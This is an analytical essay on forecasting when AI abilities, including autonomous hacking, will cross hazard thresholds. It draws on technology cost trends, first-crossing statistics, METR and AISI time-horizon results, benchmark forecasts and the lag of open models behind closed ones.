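The cost of sequencing a genome halved about every nine months between January 2008 and late 2015, but then fell more slowly. Forecasters who kept using the earlier, slower rate in 2008 expected too little progress. Any who adopted the faster rate in 2015 would have expected sequencing a genome to cost a few dollars in 2022, but it cost about $500.

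### Nuclear power: costs that rose

The cost of building nuclear power plants in the United States rose sharply while forecasts stayed low. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (Energy Information Administration, 1986) compares the estimates that electricity companies reported to the government with the plants' final costs. The figures below are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude financing.

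| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Actual cost | Actual cost divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

Estimates were still too low when the plants were 90% complete. The true record is probably worse than the table shows, because the agency left out plants due to open after 1986 and used the latest estimate as the actual cost for eight unfinished plants.

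The forecasters had little data at first. Cooper (2009), in *The Economics of Nuclear Reactors*, notes that no American plant ordered in the boom of the late 1960s was running at the start of 1970. Manufacturers had also sold some early reactors at fixed prices and absorbed the overruns, so the prices buyers paid understated the costs.

Lack of data is a weaker excuse for the later estimates. The plants begun in 1966–67 took an average of 91 months to build, so many were coming into service by 1974–75. They had cost $623 per kilowatt, and the estimate for new plants was $615, which would have been about right if costs had stopped rising eight years earlier. Actual costs went up with almost every group of plants, so the error came more from forecasters not believing a measured trend than from the trend breaking.

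Forecasters repeated the mistake decades later. Cooper, a critic of nuclear power, found that in 2001–2004 manufacturers and academics projected costs at about a third of the level suggested by reactors completed in the 1990s. By 2009, new projections averaged more than four times the earlier ones.

### Do average errors already include breaks?

Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, because the errors they measured already include the effect of several breaks.

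Farmer and Lafond also checked the forecast errors for signs of frequent breaks. If rates of progress often changed permanently, errors should grow faster with the forecast horizon than the formula predicts, and they didn't. If extreme shocks were common, errors should be unusually large at short horizons. There was little evidence of this overall. However, errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than predicted, as they would be if jumps happened occasionally. At one year, the gap was close to the limit of what chance would explain.

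The case against relying on these results is that forecasts can be accurate on average across many technologies but badly wrong for one whose trend breaks. The DNA series has 13 yearly costs, so by the paper's counting rule it supplied 28 of the 6,391 hindcasts. Only 12 of those were made before 2008 for a date in 2008 or later. Even enormous errors in those 12 would hardly change the overall distribution. Nuclear power supplied no hindcasts, because it was among the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped.

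The formula does give a wide margin of error for DNA sequencing, because DNA sequencing has the highest volatility in the sample. But Farmer and Lafond calculated that volatility from the whole series, including the sudden fall. A forecaster in 2007 would have had to estimate it from the years before the fall.

The average across many technologies is a sensible starting point when nothing distinguishes the one in question, since nobody knows for certain which trend will break next. Often something does distinguish it, such as a history of irregular progress or a new method improving quickly behind the current record, and that is a reason to widen the range beyond what the formula gives. Evidence from costs may also understate how often performance trends break. AI Impacts found no jumps in its three measures of overall value for money, which are the closest to Farmer and Lafond's data, but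 three trends are too few to settle the matter and jumps in them would have been hard to detect.

Squared error also penalises progress that is faster than expected no more than progress that is slower by the same amount. A dangerous ability that arrives late wastes some of the money spent preparing for it and may make the next warning less credible, but one that arrives early can come before any defence is ready. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction for horizons of up to 11 years, so a planner should expect early crossings about as often as late ones and set deadlines by the early end of the forecast range instead of its middle.

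## How does an error in the trend become an error in the date?

Farmer and Lafond's formula describes how far a technology is likely to stray from its trend line by a given date. A government preparing for a dangerous open model instead wants to know when a model will reach a given level of ability. The same drift and volatility determine both the error in the level and the error in the date, so a forecaster can convert one into the other.

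### Dividing by the slope

Let *d* be the distance to the threshold, meaning the natural logarithm of the threshold minus that of the best result so far. The drift *μ* is positive here because ability is rising. If ability stayed exactly on the trend line, it would reach the threshold after

*T* = *d*/*μ*

In the earlier example, a time horizon has to grow from two hours to 16, so *d* is 2.08 (the logarithm of eight). Doubling every six months gives a drift of 1.39 a year, so *T* is 1.5 years.

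Dividing an error in the level by the drift gives the error in the date. Suppose the best model's time horizon is measured as two hours but is really one. The threshold is then one doubling further away, so if the time horizon doubles every six months, the crossing comes six months later than forecast. If it doubled every two years, the crossing would come two years later than forecast. A given measurement error therefore shifts the date less when the trend is steeper.

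An error in the rate shifts the predicted date more when the threshold is further away. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the first time-horizon study by the research non-profit METR, found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 6.5 doublings beyond that, which would take 3.7 years at the central rate, 3.0 at the fastest rate in the range and 4.3 at the slowest.

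### The first crossing of a random walk

Even a forecaster who knew the level and the rate exactly could not know the date, because future shocks will speed progress up or slow it down. For an open model, the date that matters is the first time ability reaches the threshold, because weaker models released later don't undo the crossing.

If the logarithm of ability follows a random walk with drift, the time of the first crossing follows the inverse Gaussian distribution. Engineers use this distribution to predict when a part will wear out. Singpurwalla (2006), in *On competing risk and degradation processes*, gives the probability of a crossing by time *t* when shocks arrive continuously. In the notation used here, it is

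Φ((*μt* − *d*)/(*K*√*t*)) + e^(2*μd*/*K*²) × Φ(−(*μt* + *d*)/(*K*√*t*))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The first term is the chance that ability is above the threshold at time *t*. The second adds the chance that ability crossed earlier and has since fallen back.

Two numbers define the distribution. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026), which applies it to particles drifting towards a receiver, gives the mean as *d*/*μ* and the shape parameter as *d*²/*K*². The variance is the cube of the mean divided by the shape parameter, a result that Giner and Smyth (2016), in *statmod*, use in their software for the distribution. This gives

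variance of the crossing date = (*d*/*μ*)³ ÷ (*d*²/*K*²) = *dK*²/*μ*³

Since *d* equals *μT*, the variance is also (*K*/*μ*)²*T*. Its square root is the standard deviation of the date, or the spread:

spread = (*K*/*μ*)√*T*

If *K* and *μ* are yearly values and *T* is in years, the spread is in years. It grows with the square root of *T* because shocks partly cancel out, so a crossing four times as far away has twice the spread. It also depends on the ratio of volatility to drift. If one technology has twice the drift and twice the volatility of another, their crossing dates are equally uncertain for the same *T*.

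Fast progress alone therefore doesn't make dates more certain. It would if volatility stayed the same, but Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the rate of improvement. For fast trends, *K*/*μ* is roughly 0.76, the slope of their straight line, because the line's constant is small by comparison.

### The chance of an early crossing

The figures in the table come from the inverse Gaussian formula with *K*/*μ* = 0.76, assuming that the forecaster knows the true drift. They are original calculations, not published results. All figures are rounded to the nearest month.

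| Crossing date on the trend line | One-in-ten chance of crossing by | One-in-four chance by | Even chance by | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 24 | 11 | 15 | 21 | 13 |
| 36 | 19 | 25 | 33 | 16 |

If the trend line puts a crossing 12 months away, there is a 10% chance that it comes within four months and a 26% chance that it comes within six. For a crossing forecast 24 months away, the chance that it comes in half the expected time is 13%, because the spread of likely dates is smaller relative to the wait.

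The trend line gives the average crossing date, but the crossing will probably come sooner, because a few very late crossings make the average later. In the 12-month case, the chance of a crossing by month 12 is 64%, made up of a 50% chance that ability is above the threshold in that month and a 14% chance that it crossed earlier and has fallen back. A planner who treats the trend-line date as an even bet therefore expects the crossing too late. By Giner and Smyth's formula for the peak of the distribution, the most likely time is halfway through month six.

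### When the true rate is unknown

Farmer and Lafond's expected squared error, *K*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*), already allows for a drift estimated from *m* yearly changes. Taking its square root and dividing by the drift gives

spread ≈ (*K*/*μ*)√(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

With a ratio of 0.76 and five yearly changes, the spread is 10 months for a crossing expected in one year, 15 months for two years and 20 months for three. The formula is approximate because it treats the trend as equally steep whatever the true drift is. In the one-year case, the true drift has about a one-in-600 chance of being zero or negative, and then the crossing might never happen.

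*Reliability assessment model for multiple stress factors accelerated degradation test* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses an exact formula for the crossing probability of products that wear out at different rates. The formula also works for a single trend whose rate the forecaster doesn't know. For a crossing expected in 12 months, estimating the rate from five yearly changes raises the chance of a crossing within four months only from 10% to 11%, and the chance of waiting more than 24 months from 9% to 13%. Uncertainty about the rate has a larger effect on the chance of an early crossing when the threshold is far away. For a crossing expected in 36 months, the chance of a crossing by month 19 rises from 10% to 13%.

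These figures assume the forecaster knows the volatility ratio. If the forecaster instead estimates volatility from the same five changes, Farmer and Lafond's small-sample correction widens the spread from 10 months to 14.

### Do cost data carry over to AI?

The results depend heavily on the ratio of 0.76, which comes from technology costs. The ratio varies by technology and is about 0.5 for transistors and 1.0 for DNA sequencing. The curve that Farmer and Lafond fitted to the same data gives a ratio of 0.46 for a trend that doubles every six months. At that ratio, the chance that a crossing expected in 12 months comes within four months falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance that it comes within six falls from 26% to 9%. A forecaster should therefore measure the ratio on AI results before relying on the table.

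Other features of the cost data suggest a wider spread. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that were improving, which probably makes the ratio too low. Costs were also autocorrelated. If AI progress is too, the spread for a crossing expected in three years rises from 20 months to about 25, though the spread for one expected in a year hardly changes.

Yearly data also don't show how progress varies within a year. The four-month and six-month chances assume that shocks arrive evenly and independently. If good or bad luck tends to last for months, ability strays less from the trend at first, and very early crossings are rarer than the table suggests. If progress comes in rare, large jumps, a crossing can happen even while the trend line is still far from the threshold.

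### A record that rises in steps

Forecasters of dangerous abilities usually track the best result so far, which never falls. A random walk with a ratio of 0.76, however, would end lower than it began in about a third of months. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) notes that a random walk can still describe the overall trend of a process that only rises, as long as the drift dominates, but here it doesn't dominate over a few months.

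How much this matters depends on why the record never falls. If new models are sometimes worse than old ones and the record keeps only the peaks, the formula still works, because the highest value so far reaches a threshold at the same moment as the random walk itself, as Singpurwalla points out. But if ability never falls, it can't cross the threshold and then drop back, so the second term of the formula disappears. For a crossing expected in 12 months, the chance is then roughly 6% within four months and 18% within six, so the table would overstate the chance of an early crossing.

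The record also moves only when a developer releases a model. Suppose new record-setting models come out every three months. If a developer reaches the threshold at a random point between releases, the public crossing comes an average of six weeks later. However, a forecaster who treats the latest release as today's level will predict the crossing too late. If the best model came out four months ago, developers may already have made four more months of progress. Counting *T* from the release date corrects this by moving the predicted crossing four months earlier.

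### Few models and shared tests

METR's 2025 study covered 11 leading models released over six years, only seven of them from 2024 and 2025. As with monthly cost data, adding more results from the same period doesn't determine the long-run rate. A forecaster who relies only on the last two years of data has *m* = 2, which widens the spread from 15 months to 18 for a crossing expected in two years.

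The models' results also share errors because the models took the same tests. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's time horizon is too high. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that the slope of the trend is more reliable than any single model's time horizon because these errors are shared. But a shared error still affects the distance to a fixed threshold, so the forecast crossing date is too early if every time horizon is too high and too late if every one is too low.

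These errors can be large. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At one doubling every six months, that range covers 21 months of progress. If the true value is at the bottom of the range, reaching 16 hours would take another 19 months. If it is at the top, Claude Opus 4.5 has already passed 16 hours. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or about two months of progress at the same pace. The correction had less effect on earlier models, so it also made the trend less steep.

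Forecasts that allow only for measurement errors give too narrow a range of dates. METR's 2025 study gave a two-year 80% range, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, for the arrival of a one-month time horizon. METR warned that most of the uncertainty came from things the range left out, such as future changes in the trend. With six yearly changes and a crossing four years away, the spread formula gives an 80% range about five years wide at a ratio of 0.76, and about three years wide at the lower ratio from Farmer and Lafond's curve.

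With so few data points, forecasters also can't tell what shape the trend has. A reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four differently shaped curves to METR's results. All four fitted about equally well but gave different forecasts.

| Shape of the trend | Average date for a one-month time horizon | Average date for a 125-year time horizon |
|---|---|---|
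| Steady exponential growth | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which here accelerates | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, which accelerates | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

The three growing shapes give dates 10 months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the further one. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably support steady growth or slight acceleration. The author then refitted the shapes to all the data and still couldn't distinguish between them. The spread formula assumes a constant average rate, so its predicted crossing date is too late if progress is accelerating and too early if progress is levelling off.

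### An uncertain threshold

The distance to a threshold also depends on whether equal steps on the scale are equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared that with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the time horizon by ten. A forecaster who fits a trend through the easy stretch may overestimate how fast the time horizon will grow beyond it and predict too early a date for the next threshold.

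The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the tasks METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Long tasks are the hardest to time. In a comment on the reanalysis, a statistician who works with METR said that around five of the longest 30 tasks were timed.

A forecaster also has to decide how reliably a model must succeed to count as dangerous. In the reanalysis, if growth is steady, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in September 2028. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length, the average date is October 2030. People who work on METR's estimates questioned the size of this gap, which depends on how the analyst treats errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks.

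When the threshold's position is uncertain, the forecaster can calculate the crossing probability for each plausible position and average the results. Singpurwalla found that this averaging flattens the curve of crossing probability over time. Suppose ability doubles every six months, the best guess of the threshold puts the crossing 12 months away, and the true threshold is equally likely to be at that level, one doubling lower or one doubling higher. With a ratio of 0.76 and a known drift, averaging over the three positions raises the chance of a crossing within four months from 10% to 21%, but raises the chance of waiting more than 24 months only from 9% to 11%. In this case, uncertainty about the threshold mostly adds to the risk of an early crossing.

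## How well have trend forecasts of AI abilities done?

Forecasts of AI abilities have a shorter track record than forecasts of costs, which can be checked against decades of outcomes. But since early 2025, several forecasters have published figures that have been tested against later models. Some of these figures are about hacking, where closed models have already crossed hazard thresholds.

### A hacking trend that kept speeding up

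AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) expresses a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model can complete with 80% success. Each task gives the model a self-contained system with a security weakness to find and exploit. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It runs each model on all the tasks and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) so that results for old and new models stay comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

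The institute then fits an exponential curve to the most capable models at each point in time. In November 2025, the fit gave a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026, it gave 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Leaving out any single model changes the February figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

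Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, were then far above both curves. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, starting on 7 April 2026, because of its hacking ability. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Suppose a forecaster had started from Sonnet 4.5 and asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The horizon would have to grow from 16 minutes to 480, a factor of 30, or 4.9 doublings.

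| Doubling time | Time to reach eight hours | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 39 months | January 2029 |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 23 months | End of August 2027 |

AISI's suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If that means its time horizon is at least eight hours, models reached that threshold about six months after Sonnet 4.5, 17 months earlier than the faster rate implied and 33 months earlier than the slower one.

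Ordinary volatility is a poor explanation for an error this large. With a volatility ratio of 0.76 and a known drift, the inverse Gaussian formula gives about a 1% chance that a crossing expected in 23 months would come this early. The chance rises only to about 2% after allowing for uncertainty in the drift, which was estimated from little more than a year of data.

Measurement error is also a poor explanation. The faster rate could only have been right if Sonnet 4.5's true time horizon was over three hours. Uneven difficulty could account for a little of the gap. If difficulty rises as little across short hacking tasks as Nguyen and Fithian found it does across short software tasks, going from 16 minutes to 30 required almost no improvement in ability. That still leaves four doublings, which would take 19 months at the faster rate.

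The eight-hour figure is rough because it rests on only six tasks, few of which have human timings. A larger set might have included long tasks that Mythos Preview finds harder. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the suite can't measure how far the model's ability extends beyond eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit therefore keeps the trend measurable, but the resulting time horizons understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

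AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction" and says the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, so the failed forecast in the table is not AISI's. But AISI tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and a government that wants to estimate when AI will reach a threshold has to extend some curve.

### How far off the trend was Mythos Preview?

A single test suite can exaggerate a jump. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, instead uses about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's. Epoch AI runs the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability. The index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The Cyber ECI applies a modified version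 of this method to hacking.

The researchers had to set a maximum score for each benchmark because some tasks are faulty or impossible. In ExploitGym, for example, models try to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. Its creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the required kind of attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum.

On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer benchmarks such as ExploitGym, because it scored near the maximum on some older ones. A forecaster who followed only the older benchmarks would have seen a smaller jump.

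Epoch AI's figure of seven months is much less than the 17 months in the worked example, but the two figures measure different gaps. Epoch AI measured Mythos Preview's distance from a line fitted through many models. The example extends a rate from one model, which may already have been below AISI's line, and relies on six long tasks. Seven months is the better estimate of how far ahead Mythos Preview was in general, but the error for a particular threshold can be much larger, as it is in the example.

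Both results depend on which version of the model the testers had. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, and the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. The difference on the index was equal to roughly four months of progress. AISI also found that a later version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. A forecaster who counts model releases will miss improvements like these.

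The lead also applies to only part of hacking, since the benchmarks mostly test exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported finding far more flaws than before, but Epoch AI points out that they were also spending far more on the search and that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

### Benchmark scores a year ahead

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks at the start of 2026. An agent is a model that can act on its own over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Cybench of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research tasks.

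Because percentage scores have a ceiling, the forecasters worked in two steps. First they fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models against their release dates. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Then they fitted an S-curve from Elo rating to benchmark score:

Elo = *a* × date + *b*

score = *σ*(*c* × Elo + *e*)

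The function *σ* is the S-curve, which runs from 0 to 1. A forecaster puts in a future date, reads off the expected rating and converts it into a score.

Pimpale and colleagues compared this method with five others by hindcasting. They fitted each method to older models and tested it on the best of the newer ones, using 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. The "common factor" is a single number that summarises a model's scores across several benchmarks.

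| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the common factor | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The common factor did best, but the researchers chose Elo because nearly all leading models had a rating. Some test periods were only two months long, so the hindcasts are weak evidence for forecasts a year ahead.

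The forecasts came in pairs because a model's score depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting its best performance on a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public setup.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple setup | Forecast for January 2026, best setup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 81% at the end of 2025 |
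| Cybench | 55% | 66% | Close to the maximum by April 2026 |

The SWE-bench outcome comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The forecast was six points too high, which is within the method's typical error. Other forecasts were also too high. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected 88% by the end of the year. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

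On Cybench, by contrast, the forecast appears to have been too cautious. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029. Epoch AI says Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" the benchmark. If that means a score of at least 90%, agents reached the threshold by April 2026, the first month of the range. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because nearly all their data came from models that predated reasoning models.

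Elicitation affected the forecast dates even more than the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for reaching 90% was March 2026 with the best setup and January 2028, 22 months later, with the simple one. This is a particular problem for open models, because anyone can keep improving the setup long after the weights are public. On RE-Bench, the 95% range for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help a planner and would be hard to prove wrong.

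### Forecasts of METR's time horizons

METR's 2025 study estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the long run, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, points out that only six models supported the faster rate, which made it speculative at the time. In January 2026, one of the study's main authors wrote on METR's site that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. Over nine months, the long-run rate implies 2.4-fold growth, and the faster rate implies 3.5- to 8-fold growth.

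The better-supported rate therefore gave the worse forecast, because a long history only helps if the rate has stayed roughly the same. METR's 2026 update didn't settle which rate to use. When METR combined its new estimates with the old ones for the earliest models, the doubling time was still 196 days, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a headline figure, based on recent models, of tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

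Some people had expected even faster progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls arguments in early 2025 that a model might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August. No model did, and in mid-January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was still under five hours. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, which was faster than before but without the very large jumps the arguments implied.

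A forecast for 2026 made the opposite error. On 14 January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure for December would be over 100 hours.

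That revision is a judgement, not a measured outcome. The 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure the year's later models. Measurement is still difficult. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". When the date of a time-horizon forecast arrives, the forecast may therefore be impossible to score.

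The score also depends on which version of a forecast is used. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's model. But the graph it originally published contained an error and showed a faster curve, and the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. Across all the project's numerical predictions, which also cover company revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up research, progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the forecast pace.

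Progress may have sped up again since then. In an October 2026 study, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. A hazard threshold that was 12 months away at the old rate would be about six months away at the new one, and between four and nine months away across the range.

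METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Would better inputs or better forecasters help?

Forecasters can use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of release dates. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of open models to estimate what score developers can attain with a given amount of training compute.

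To estimate how well the best models do at each level of compute without letting a few outliers decide the answer, the researchers fitted an S-curve that 98% of models at each level should fall below. They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. The gap was larger on a test of following instructions and largest on a test of difficult mathematics, where more than the expected 2% of later models beat the curve.

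The four stable results are less reassuring for hazard forecasts than they look. The curve is meant to have 2% of models above it, so an error of two percentage points can mean that 4% are. A single model is enough to cross a threshold, and that model is likely to be one of those above the curve. The hindcasts also extended only one period ahead, typically three months, and only to amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they don't test forecasts for larger training runs.

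Mathematical ability can improve faster than a forecast based on scale predicts. In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score of a model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. Better training methods can therefore enable a small open model to reach a level that once seemed to require a much larger one. The study didn't include hacking, but hacking also requires reasoning over many steps, so it may behave more like mathematics than like the tests of knowledge, where the curve held steady.

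A government could also ask an AI model to do the forecasting. Merrill, Lee and Karger (*Is Capability a Liability?*, 2026) tested language models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then reverse, such as infections in an epidemic. Each model gave five percentiles for the future value, and the researchers scored all five instead of just the middle one.

More capable models did worse on these series. In simulated epidemics, the correlation between a model's ECI and the quality of its forecasts was −0.62, but it was +0.61 when the series grew in a straight line before falling. The more capable models recognised exponential growth and extended it further, so their 90th-percentile forecasts were far too high when the growth ended. The same pattern appeared in 1,339 real measles outbreaks, where more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead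 (−0.41).

AI ability looks like the kind of series that causes this failure, except that the best score so far can't fall, whereas an epidemic can collapse. Merrill and colleagues' tests included a strategy game in which the number of technologies a player has discovered also can't fall. Stronger models were slightly better at forecasting that number, although the difference could be chance. They were also better at yes-or-no questions about the game, and whether a model will cross a threshold by a given date is a yes-or-no question. The danger of this failure is greater when a planner asks a model for the earliest plausible crossing. If AI progress slowed sharply, a strong model's answer would probably be too early.

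### The size and direction of the errors

Forecast errors in scores, growth factors and time horizons are easier to compare when converted to waiting times. The table shows how long each forecast implied a change would take and how long it actually took.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour hacking tasks, from Sonnet 4.5 at AISI's February 2026 rate | 23 months | About 6 months |
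| 90% on Cybench, from February 2025 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 22 months | At most 14 months |
| Sixfold growth in METR's time horizon, at the seven-month doubling time | 18 months | 9 months |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, from April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | About 3 months | More than 8 months |

Both hacking forecasts and the long-run trend in time horizons were too slow. The predicted changes took between about a quarter and two-thirds of the expected time. The forecast that was too fast was for a percentage score that was already at 72% at the time. Scores often rise more slowly as they approach the maximum, and faulty tasks can make the last few points unattainable.

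These cases don't show that trend forecasts generally underestimate progress. The three slow forecasts share a cause, since all relied at least partly on data from before reasoning models or from those models' first year. The example from AISI's data is also one of the worst available, because it ends at a jump people already knew about. Forecasts that assumed a sharp acceleration in 2025, such as the arguments Greenblatt recalls, overestimated progress.

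The errors help show how volatile AI progress is compared with its drift, which the cost data left open. METR's time horizons were nine months ahead of the long-run trend after only nine months. For a trend based on six yearly changes, that is about 1.1 times the typical error if the volatility ratio is 0.76, and 1.8 times if it is 0.46. One error can't determine the ratio, but this one fits the higher value better, so planners have little reason to prefer the narrower range of dates that the lower ratio implies.

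Forecasts can underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate real-world ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI completes in actual work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 21 months at the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's results. If a hazard threshold depends on messy real-world work, a model may pass the test almost two years before it can do the harm.

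That gap may be smaller for attackers, because they can pick targets and tasks that suit the model. If the trend puts a hacking threshold 12 months away, the three slow forecasts suggest preparing for a closed model to cross it in three to eight months. An open model would cross it later, by however long open models lag behind closed ones.

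## How far behind closed models are open ones, and how steady is the gap?

Estimates published since late 2025 put open models about two to ten months behind closed ones. Much of that range comes from analysts measuring the lag in different ways.

### Matching a score to a date

An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives its score as 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models from different years. Its lag was 64 days, measured from the release of Claude Fable 5.1.

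The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

When a new open model crosses a hazard threshold, the threshold is more likely to lie between the previous open record and the new model's score than exactly at that score. Closed models passed that lower level earlier, so the new model's lag on release day is about the shortest lag for any threshold it crosses.

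*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) allows for this by timing many levels separately. It sets score levels on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each level. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels on 12 September 2024 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 passed some of them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each of those levels. A new open model can also be the first to pass levels that closed models reached much earlier. On one reasoning test, Kimi K2.5 passed a level that closed models had reached about ten months before, although they had reached Kimi K2.5's actual score more recently than that.

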